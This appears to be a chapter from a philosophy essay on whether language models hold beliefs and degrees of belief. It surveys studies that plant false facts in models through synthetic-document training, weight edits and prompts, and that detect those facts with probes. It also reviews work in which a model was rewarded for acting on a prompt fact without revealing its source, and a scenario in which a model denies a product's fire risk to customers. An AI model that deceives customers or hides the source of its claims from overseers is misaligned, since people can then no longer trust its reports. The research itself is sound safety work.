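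This works well for what a model learned in training, but less well for the sister. Suppose the woman then asks about her tax return. The move to Lisbon doesn't affect those answers, but the chatbot will use it as soon as she mentions a holiday. If the chatbot has a belief about the sister in the meantime, it is a standing one, yet the weights contain nothing about her. The chatbot can return to the move only because the software keeps the conversation. So a standing belief could rest on the weights or on the context, and one that rests on the context ends with the conversation.

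### Helton's argument

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that nobody believes something unless she could give it up in the face of evidence. As Goldstein and Levinstein present the argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone believes a thing only if she ought to change her mind about it when she meets strong evidence against it.
2. She ought to do something only if she can.
3. So she believes a thing only if she can change her mind about it when she meets strong evidence against it.

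This seems to count against language models, because their weights normally stay fixed after training. A user may prove to a chatbot that it is wrong, but the next conversation starts from the same weights, and the chatbot will probably make the same mistake. If a model learns only in training, then it can't revise anything afterward, and by Helton's argument it has no beliefs.

One could dispute the second premise, since a man who has gambled away a loan still ought to repay it even though he can't. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept the premises for the sake of argument and reply that models also learn from their prompts. A model often does better at naming Marie Curie's nationality after seeing Einstein's and Gandhi's, because the examples show what kind of answer we want. In 2021 Xie and colleagues compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that uses the rules of probability to work out what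 hidden idea connects the examples in a prompt. GPT-2 also learned quickly, and it improved with more examples.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a model could have occurrent beliefs, which change with the evidence in a conversation, even if it has no dispositional ones. In that case, the model's weights would hold fixed representations that guide its behavior but that it has no obligation to revise. Goldstein and Levinstein add that people forget things too, so a model can change its mind even if the change doesn't last.

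The result is odd because a model would believe that Paris is in France only when the subject came up. The oddity disappears if the believer is an instance, meaning the model at work on one conversation. What an instance is disposed to say about Paris depends on both the weights and the text so far, so its dispositions can change while the weights stay the same. It could therefore have standing beliefs that it can revise.

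Helton's argument, however, calls for a prompt that gives evidence against something the model learned in training. The examples in the Curie prompt do not quite meet this requirement, because they only show the model what the user wants.

### When the prompt contradicts the training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B questions that it could mostly answer correctly. They wrote the start of each reply so that the model appeared to have searched the web and found a detailed but false account. When the model finished the reply, it often went along with the false account. The same account had the least effect in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. It had more effect when a user supplied it, especially a user who sounded confident and authoritative, and the most when it seemed to come from the web.

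This is some evidence that models respond to evidence as Helton's argument requires, since a sensible person also gives more weight to some sources than to others. The account was false, but an encyclopedia with a mistake in it can mislead people too. The experiment doesn't show whether the model changed its mind or only reported what the search had found.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured this difference in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They put a false statement in the system prompt, between markers that labelled it as a fact, and asked questions that depended on it. The model went along with the statement in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of responses did so without mentioning that the statement came from the prompt. When a user objected twice, the model stood by the false statement to the end in only 0.6% of conversations.

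The model named the statement's source and gave way when the user objected. Together, these results suggest that it mostly treated the statement as a claim in its prompt, while what it had learned in training remained available. Either result alone would be weak evidence. Someone who says "according to the email, the bridge is closed" usually believes that it is closed, and the model's giving way doesn't show much here because the user was right and the model had learned the true answer in training.

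### Planting a fact

Safety researchers would like to be able to change what a model takes to be true. For example, if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, they could learn more by making it believe that nobody is. Slocum and colleagues compared ways of doing this. They use "belief depth" to mean the degree to which a planted fact behaves like facts the model learned in ordinary training.

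This comparison can show that a model believes a planted fact only if we already accept that it believes ordinary facts. If a model believes that Paris is in France, and a planted fact resembles that one in every way that matters to belief, then the model believes the planted fact too. But a skeptic can accept the resemblance and say that the model believes neither.

The researchers wrote 24 false facts and sorted them into four grades of plausibility:

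| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the claim conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
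| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

The researchers wrote several paragraphs about each fact, describing a world in which it is true, because a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't specify whether the year would have a different length or something would keep it the same.

They then tried three methods of planting the facts:

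- **Prompts.** Another model wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, all as convincing as it could make them, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Direct edits to the weights.** A method called AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a store that links a subject to what the model says about it, and replaces the second half of the link. For example, it can change the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Since it handles only short statements, the researchers had to break each story into single sentences.
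- **Training on synthetic documents.** Another model wrote 40,000 documents for each fact, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all of which took the fact for granted. The researchers then trained the model on them, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Training on documents takes far more computing than writing prompts, because each fact needs thousands of documents and its own training run. Generating the 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model. A false claim usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious claims needed the most. How likely the model was to pick the false answer over the true one before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked. Similarly, a person would be easier to convince of a false golf story than of a new law of gravity.

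### Using the fact elsewhere

The first of the three criteria for belief depth is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't ask about it. Slocum and colleagues tested this for the false claim about cakes with three kinds of task. They asked for code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe, where the temperature would matter only incidentally. They asked what safety rules a commercial bakery's kitchen needs, which depends on how hot the ovens are. And they asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

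Models trained on documents generally gave answers that fitted the planted claims, except for many of the egregious ones. The model trained on an altered law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the same kind of answers to direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Direct edits failed, and the edited models often picked up one part of the story but not the rest.

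The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. When the documents all paraphrased a single account, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with more varied documents, but much worse on distant tasks. So a model can learn to give an answer without using it elsewhere, and a test that only asks direct questions would not detect this.

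Interpretationists and dispositionalists have the most reason to accept this criterion, because they look for belief in what a system does across many situations. But models given a convincing prompt met it almost as well as models trained on documents. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence, a pattern of numbers found in some plants and shells. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the model trained on the claim and the model that read it in its prompt both said yes and cited the same invented studies. An actor who has studied his part can also apply it to questions that aren't in the script.

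The researchers also left out answers that didn't clearly fit either version, which hides some of the evidence. We would expect a model that is between believing and not believing to give both temperatures or hedge between them, so a dispositionalist would want to count those answers.

Without precautions, models trained on synthetic documents mentioned the planted subject where it didn't belong. A model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for a nerve disease, might bring up the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Most people who believe something about a drug don't mention it in unrelated conversations. The researchers reduced the problem by including the ordinary web pages in training and by putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document, which taught the model to bring up the subject when the marker was present.

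### Standing up to a challenge

The second criterion is whether the model keeps asserting the planted fact under scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false, and asked it to answer from common sense. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. In the planted story, it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the model that had the story only in its prompt now answered, correctly, that it had failed.

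The same thing happened when another model argued against the claim for four rounds and pointed out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on documents usually maintained it, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented story. When the researchers presented known facts that contradicted the claim, these models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which allowed them to accept both the claim and the facts.

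The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and got it to reason at greater length in four ways. One was to ask it to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a full working day. None of the four consistently weakened the planted claims, though the researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself. Within a line of reasoning, the model switched between the false version and the true one in at most about 10% of cases. In one example about cakes, it noted that people commonly recommend 350°F, weighed this against the planted temperature of 450°F, and chose 450°F.

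The test also helps separate belief from pretending. When the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did so when answering direct questions, but much less often when a wrong answer would cause real harm. Models trained on documents still gave the false answer in those cases, at least for subtle claims and claims about events before the end of the training data. If they had only been pretending, their aim of avoiding harm should have made them stop.

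Planted claims that were egregiously false held up less well under scrutiny. One was a false law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked it to find the falsehood, it picked out the law.

The request may have helped, since it revealed that the text contained a mistake and so gave the model a reason to look for the least plausible claim. But models with more plausible planted facts usually failed to find theirs, even with the same hint. The gravity model seems to have kept the true law alongside the planted one. A representationalist would say that it had stored both, and that the question determined which one it retrieved. A dispositionalist could say that it was between believing and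 not believing the planted law, like Ben, who knows that the bridge is closed but drives towards it.

Surviving a challenge is not always a sign of belief. Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence, and some of these challenges were strong evidence. The model was correctly warned that it had learned something false, and its opponent in the debate was right. A planted claim that survived every challenge would look more like a reflex or an obsession than a belief.

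But the model became much less likely to repeat a planted claim when it appeared to have searched the web and found a full account of the truth. The same experiment had led ordinary models to accept falsehoods. So models revised planted facts and ordinary ones in much the same way, as a dispositionalist should expect if models have the same attitude to both.

The models took less account of a document's reliability in training than in conversation. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the synthetic documents to quote real, well-known experts, invented experts, or none, and this made no difference to how well the models learned the facts. They also added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice made the training less effective only for the egregious claims. Yet when the researchers asked a model directly whether such a document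 was reliable, it easily spotted the notice. A person who believed a newspaper story would normally stop believing it on finding that every copy carried a notice saying the story was false.

One change to the training did stop the model from adopting the claims. The researchers began each training conversation by telling the model that the claims were false and that it had to pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction after training, the model gave the true answers again. They suspect that the model learned the claims as part of a role and dropped them when it stopped playing that role.

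### Looking the same inside

The third criterion compares how a model represents planted facts and ordinary ones, which is the kind of evidence a representationalist looks for. Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, it is closest to uniformity, because the same probe has to work on both kinds of fact. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel would give the result no weight in itself, though it might help him predict what the model will do.

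Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the activations from true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. They applied it to each planted claim and to the true claim it contradicted, and counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the true one as false. Training on documents and prompting both succeeded for most planted claims that were not egregiously false.

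A prompted model can pass this test and still abandon the claim as soon as someone asks it to reconsider. The probe may therefore be detecting what the current text presents as true, as it might in the battery shop example, rather than what the model would keep asserting when challenged.

The researchers next looked for any difference that would reveal the planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained a probe to tell false from true on 59 of these 60, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each had been left out once. They included true planted facts so that the probe could not simply detect which facts they had planted.

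The probe recognised most of the false statements. But when the researchers had used documents, it missed all those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. It found no consistent difference between the statements it missed and true ones.

The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe caught. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers think the probe may have relied on this difference. The probe also responded to signs that something was hypothetical or that it was normal. Someone who heard one fact from an excitable teacher and read another in a textbook might remember them differently and believe both.

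Passing the test also shows only that a planted fact resembles an ordinary one in the respects that the probe can detect, and those may not be what makes a state a belief. To show that they are, researchers would have to edit the representation and check the effect, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

### One model for any fact

Researchers who use documents to teach facts have to train a new model for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would treat any statement between the markers in its prompt as something it already knew. They generated documents about many false facts and put each fact between the markers at the start of its documents. They also included some true facts, so that the model wouldn't take the markers as a sign of falsehood. Then they tested it on false facts it hadn't been trained on.

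An answer counted as a success only if it agreed with the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B succeeded 9% of the time before the training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000. A trained model from another family was given a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history gives Cupertino in 1976, the model invented a 2006 rebranding to explain the difference.

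When challenged, these models held to the fact less often than models trained on a single fact. They went along with it and stuck to it through two objections in 47% of conversations. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with the facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of its answers. It had mostly learned to follow the markers. Larger models know more and may be harder to fool in this way, though Slocum and colleagues found that training on documents worked as well or better in larger models.

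Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This raised the 47% to 55%. They point out that the reward could have taught the model to hide its source without changing how strongly it believed the fact, which makes the behavioural tests harder to trust.

So they also looked inside, with a method called the Jacobian lens. It translates activations in the middle of the network into the words that they make the model more likely to produce later. At the point where the model had just finished reading the fact, they counted how many of the ten strongest words were words like "false" or "mistaken". The averages were:

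| Model | False fact in the prompt | True fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Model trained to accept any marked fact | 0.013 | 0.010 |

A model trained on documents about one false fact scored 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts planted in other models. This is good evidence that the original model detected the conflict with its training even when it went along with the prompt, and that training on the documents removed this reaction. But a model that had stopped checking its prompt would get the same low score. Training on the documents also reduced the reaction to false statements that appeared in the prompt without the markers, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the low score seems to come partly from the model checking its prompt less rather than from believing the false fact.

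Training gave the model a tendency to treat whatever stands between the markers as known, but the facts themselves remained in the prompt. If someone edits one line, the same model will place Canada's capital in the Himalayas in one conversation and in Ontario in the next. If the beliefs belong to the weights, they change implausibly easily. If they belong to the instance, an instance given a false claim has accepted it. This still differs from most human beliefs, because the instance accepted the claim because of where it appeared, without any supporting evidence. When Sutradhar and Roger say that the model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does.

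They also found that training on a single fact changes more than one belief. They asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Models that had each learned one false fact from documents gave it 34%, and the model trained to accept any marked fact gave it 12%. All of them still recognised real things as real. A person who picks up one false belief about a film doesn't usually become more willing to believe in rivers that nobody has heard of. Tests of the planted fact alone would not reveal this difference between planted facts and ordinary learning.

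### The battery case

The owner's instruction is in the system prompt, where Slocum and colleagues found that false accounts had the least effect. The instruction also only tells the model what to say to customers, without giving any reason to think it is true. So in the shop, the model can probably still use its information that the battery can burn. A tester could check by telling the model that something in its instructions is false and asking it to answer from what it learned in training.

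This would show at most that the model had a standing belief about the fire risk. A human assistant who read about battery fires years ago and hasn't thought of them since may sincerely tell a customer that there is no danger. To call the denial a lie, we would want evidence that the information had some effect on the model as it wrote its answer. Finding words like "false" with the Jacobian lens at that point would be such evidence, though the lens can't show whether the model meant to deceive her.

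The owner could also train the model on thousands of invented articles in which the battery is fireproof. A claim about one product is much easier to plant than a new law of gravity. The model would then probably deny the fire risk in the neutral conversation too, leave it off the insurer's list, and defend the claim if the customer argued. On any view that says the model can have beliefs, its answer to her would be much closer to an honest mistake than to a lie. A tester who compared its answers in the shop and in the neutral conversation would find no conflict. A more useful test would be to let the model find a report of the fires on the web and see whether it changes its answer.

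## Degrees of belief: token probabilities, stated confidence and choices

Two people may both believe that a battery can catch fire, but with different confidence. They differ in credence, or degree of belief. If language models have beliefs, perhaps they have credences too. Researchers look for them in the probabilities a model computes for its next token, the numbers it states when asked how sure it is, and the choices it makes when the best choice depends on how likely something is.

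### Why a token's probability is not a credence

Token probabilities apply to words rather than propositions. Suppose a model is given the text "The capital of Australia is" and assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, with the rest spread over words such as "located" and "a". The remaining 0.3 doesn't reflect doubt that Canberra is the capital, because a continuation such as "located in the south-east" doesn't name another city. The same proposition can be worded in many ways, and the model divides its probability among them.

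The probability also depends on the preceding text. If the same sentence appears in a story about a schoolboy who gets every answer wrong, a good predictor will give "Sydney" a high probability, without necessarily becoming any less sure of Australia's capital.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose using a question to connect a model's token probabilities to its degrees of belief in propositions. They suggest that the more strongly a model believes that p, the more likely it is to answer "yes" to "Is it the case that p?" They call this link the Minimal Assent Connection.

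The probability of "yes" is too low to be the credence itself, for two reasons. The model may agree in other words, such as "sure" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent. The model may also avoid the question, for example by saying that an AI can't comment on such matters, so they leave evasive replies out and compare assent only with dissent:

as(p) = the sum of P(reply | "Is it the case that p?") over all replies that assent

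ds(p) = the same sum over all replies that dissent

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.56 and other forms of agreement 0.16, so as(p) is 0.72. It gives "no" 0.16 and other denials 0.02, so ds(p) is 0.18. The remaining 0.10 goes to evasions, which the calculation leaves out, so the model's credence is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. Researchers can't list every way of agreeing, so in practice they may use only "yes" and "no", which here would give 0.56 / 0.72, or about 0.78.

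Replies such as "I am quite sure" are a harder case. Hofweber and colleagues do not use them to determine a model's credence, because a speaker should say she is sure only if her credence is high. If the reply helped to determine the credence, we could not use the credence to check whether the reply was appropriate.

The formula doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, since each comes from its own question. Hofweber and colleagues intend this. They hold that a rational believer's credences should add up to 1, but that a model can have credences that don't. Their argument for this standard comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who measured how far credences are from the truth with the Brier score. The score counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squared differences from the credences. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p scores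 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of them is true. If she lowered both to 0.5, she would score 0.50, so she could get closer to the truth without learning anything about p. Joyce proved that any credences that break the rules of probability can be improved in this way.

The argument applies only to believers that aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues think a model can acquire this aim from posttraining but not from pretraining alone. It is also hard to tell whether a model meets the standard. A model trained on contradictory text may contradict itself because it is irrational or because it learned the text well. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained a new model on partly artificial text whose consistency they could control. Its probabilities seemed to track how inconsistent the text was.

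### Keeling and Street's doubts

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 75% confident of something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what such statements mean, whether models have credences, and whether anyone can measure them.

They argue that researchers mean these statements literally. The statements can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because they are about film directors and logic problems as well as about which word comes next. They also aren't just labels for useful numbers. A weather service needs only calibrated forecasts, meaning that it rains on 80% of the days for which it forecast an 80% chance of rain. But many of the researchers also want models to be honest, and worry that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This worry makes sense only if a model could have its own confidence,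 different from the one it imitates.

Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Credences might best explain what models can do, such as keeping track of their position in a text-based maze, but statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but that doesn't show that the model believes it. A probe would also work if the model had desires and happened to want true things more often than false ones. And an internal state could mark a statement as true without coming in degrees.

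They also argue that the usual methods might not detect credences even if models have them. When a model states its confidence, the software picks the number partly at random, so the same model may give 75% now and 90% a minute later. A single answer is therefore a noisy measurement, but it can still be informative if the noise is small compared with the differences being measured.

Researchers can reduce the noise by asking many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 separate replies, they infer a confidence of about 95%. Keeling and Street object that the result depends on settings the user chooses. One is the temperature T, which makes replies more or less varied:

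P(token k) = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the score that the network gives to token k. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only options, and at T = 1 the model gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, or odds of 3 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds are squared to 9 to 1, and the probability of "yes" rises to 90%. At T = 2 it falls to about 63%. The model's confidence presumably doesn't change when the user changes T.

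Keeling and Street accept that sampling from all the tokens at the training temperature would fix this. But they see no reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. The two don't match in people. For example, someone who is 60% sure that Fincher directed the film will name him every time we ask, because he is her best guess.

They also consider and reject a rule for token probabilities that is the same as Hofweber and colleagues' formula. If "yes" counts because it expresses an attitude to the proposition, then so should "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". But a 70% probability of saying "yes" and a 12% probability of saying "probably" are on different scales, and nobody knows how to combine them. This matters most for cautious models. Suppose a model answers "probably" 98% of the time, "yes" 1.9% and "no" 0.1%. The formula gives it a credence of 0.95 based on only 2%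 of its replies, although its usual answer suggests a lower credence. Another problem is that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing but can get different probabilities.

Both objections apply to inferring a credence from a model's answer to a single prompt. The model might still have a stable degree of confidence that its answers to many different prompts each express imperfectly.

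### Asking a model to bet

Choices are evidence of another kind, because they show what a degree of confidence does. Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease. We offer it a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. For someone with credence p, the expected gain is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The bet breaks even when p is one third, or about 33%. At 60%, the expected gain is 0.8 points, so the model should accept. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 breaks even when p is 1/(r + 1).

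If the model declines, it may not really have a credence of 60%. Or it may have one but be risk-averse, or not care about points. A single refusal can't distinguish these explanations, but we can offer the model bets on many patients. If it is risk-averse, it will accept only at better than fair odds, and it will still accept more often as its stated confidence rises. If its stated confidence is unrelated to its choices, we won't see that pattern.

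Economists face the same problem with people, and usually assume that people want more money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, think that assumption would be hard to justify for a model. People who have just stated a probability may choose differently because they stated it, but researchers can avoid this with a model by asking for the probability and the choice in separate conversations.

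### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* starts from the idea that a model has some degree of belief about each case, which its answers reflect with varying accuracy. It therefore doesn't treat any one answer as the belief. If the idea is right, a tester who works out the degree of belief from some of the answers should be able to predict the others.

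They used 500 cases from each of the three domains in their branching experiment: kidney patients, games of Werewolf and social science experiments. Each case had one unknown with two possible values, such as whether the patient had the disease. For every case they asked a model 16 questions:

- Three asked how likely the unknown was: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
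- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four told the model to act if the probability was at least 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%.
- Four offered bets that break even at the same percentages.
- Four stated how much worse one mistake was than the other, for example that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. These also have the same break-even points.

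Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, for the model's degree of belief. They linked it to each yes-or-no decision j by

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x). The two constants determine where the model switches from no to yes, and how sharply. Take a decision for which the switch is at z = 1/3. If β is 4, the model says yes about 99% of the time when z is 0.6, and 35% of the time when z is 0.3. If β is 0.5, the figures are 63% and 48%, and the belief hardly affects the decision.

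For the stated probability they used

P(stated number | z) = Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 with mean z. The constant φ sets how tightly the stated numbers cluster around z. If z is 0.3 and φ is 20, about two thirds of the stated numbers fall between 20% and 40%. A similar equation covers the two multiple-choice estimates.

The equations are deliberately simple, because a single number has endless decimal places and could in principle encode any list of answers. Looser equations could therefore fit behaviour that has nothing to do with belief. In a blog post, Wilder adds that predictability isn't enough for belief and agrees with Dennett that the system must also be roughly rational. Requiring β to be positive builds in a small part of this rationality, because the model must then become more willing to screen a patient as its belief that she is ill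 grows. When Smolin and Wilder allowed two hidden numbers or more flexible curves, their predictions did not noticeably improve.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on some of the cases. For others, they calculated z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then calculated z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Suppose a model screens patients A and B but not C and D, and the predicted chances of screening are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.6 for C and 0.2 for D. There are four pairs of one screened and one unscreened patient. The screened patient has the higher predicted chance in every pair except B and C, so the concordance is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect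 ordering gives 1.

For the most capable of the nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores generally rose with a model's general ability, and weaker models scored much lower. A weak model's choices followed z only loosely, while a strong model's switched almost cleanly from no to yes.

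In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two of the three ways of posing the decision, such as thresholds and bets, and predicted answers to the third. They also predicted answers in one domain using only data from the other two. For the best models, the predictions were still highly accurate when both the domain and the way of posing the decision were new.

They also found that a single stated probability is a good measurement of z in the strongest models. On its own, it gave more than 90% of the above-chance predictive success that they got from all the other answers together. It was much worse for weak models. This weakens Keeling and Street's objection to stated confidence, at least for capable models and questions like these, because chance affects each number too little to stop it from predicting what the model will do.

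Concordance depends only on the order of the cases, so a model that should accept a bet once it is 33% sure could wait until it was 70% sure and still score well. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the value of z at which each model switched with the value its instructions implied. Weaker models showed framing effects, switching at different points when the same decision was worded differently. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was presented as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model plotted, stayed closest to the instructed values, and the framing effects largely disappeared.

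They take no position on whether such effects are irrational, since someone who dislikes risk may reasonably be less willing to bet than to follow a rule. They suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. When such a model gives a confidence of 60%, it is turning a vaguer degree of belief into a number, and it may do so differently when it decides whether to bet.

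### What a good prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder say that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They studied single decisions about one unknown and expect further work to show whether the method works for other kinds of tasks. They also warn against assuming that models form or revise beliefs the way people do.

A much simpler system could pass the test, such as a program that gives each patient a risk score based only on age and answers all 16 questions from that score. One hidden number would predict its answers almost perfectly, but few people would say that the program had an opinion about a patient's kidneys. This is the thermostat objection again, and an interpretationist can give the same reply, that we already have an easier explanation of the program. But the example shows that agreement among the answers isn't enough. We would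 also want them to change together, and in the right direction, when the model gets a blood test result that bears on the diagnosis.

The 16 answers for a case also come from separate runs of the model on the same description. The hidden number therefore describes a tendency the runs share, and a single conversation can differ from it, as Smolin and Wilder's experiment with branching lines of reasoning showed.

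### Evidence that stated confidence and action come apart

Smolin and Wilder were responding to several studies that found models incoherent, including Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths's *Incoherent probability judgments in large language models* (2024) and Chacha Chen and colleagues' *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026). Both papers examine whether the probabilities that models state obey the rules of probability. For example, giving rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 50% chance breaks those rules, since the two should add up to 100%.

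Such a person may still act sensibly on her estimates, so this kind of incoherence doesn't show that her stated confidence is unrelated to her choices. Yamin and colleagues tested the two separately. They gave four models descriptions of 200 patients from each of four medical datasets. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition, and in another they asked for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to make.

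If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has picked up about a patient, the model's diagnosis should add nothing to it. Among patients given a 30% probability of illness, those the model diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the others. If they are ill more often, the diagnosis reflects information that the stated probability leaves out.

All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test. Yamin and colleagues then measured how much the diagnosis improved predictions of who was ill. The average improvement was about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 set to reason at length, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, though the figures varied widely between datasets. So the numbers from the stronger models leave out a little of the information in their diagnoses.

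They also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever. Yamin and colleagues proved that these two tests together cover everything a tester can learn from stated beliefs and choices of this kind without making assumptions about the model's preferences. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass both tests, so passing them doesn't prove sincerity.

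Comparing the probabilities with one another gave a different result. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of being a smoker, a 50% chance of heart disease if she smokes and a 10% chance if she doesn't. If it isn't told whether she smokes, it should put her chance of heart disease at 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). Models typically missed the correct figure by much more than an ordinary statistical program did, and those that did well on the earlier tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

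Part of this may come from the questions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two programs that sort short texts into categories and found large disagreements between decisions made in one step and the same decisions made in two. Joy notes that splitting a question changes its wording and the available options, so the program may be answering a somewhat different question. The same could be true of questions about a patient who may or may not smoke.

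Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger gaps between confidence and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three experiments:

- **Betting.** The models gave their confidence in predictions about future events and later bet on them at the odds of a prediction market. Pal and colleagues told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model put more than 79% of its bets on the side that its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet against themselves most of the time.
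- **Searching.** The models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but the link was usually modest, and for some models almost absent.
- **Standing firm.** A user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were only moderately more likely to keep the answers they were confident about. GPT-4o did best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones.

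Lack of skill at betting does not explain the first result, because most of the models bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, and three bet exactly the right amount. But the betting prompt showed the market's odds, and the question about confidence did not. A model that trusted the market could reasonably have changed its mind after seeing the odds. If it came to agree with the market entirely, neither side would be a good bet, and its choice would show little about the confidence it had stated earlier. Trust in the market might explain some of the bets, but not the searches.

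Pal and colleagues also found that well-calibrated models weren't much more likely to act on their confidence. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between task performance and consistency was 0.51, so even in their data, models that were better at the task tended to be somewhat more consistent.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a related failure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining scores 0. A model should then answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The models often gave useful estimates of their confidence, but mostly went on answering when the penalties were high. Using those estimates to decide when to decline would have made the losses much smaller. The title of Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than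 Correctness*, suggests a possible source of such gaps. A model's stated confidence may reflect how firmly it has settled on an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

### How far the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of models. GPT-4o and the small open models in Pal's study are several generations behind GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weak models' actions only loosely follow their beliefs. But the two studies used different models, and a trend across nine models does not prove that the newest ones would pass Pal's tests.

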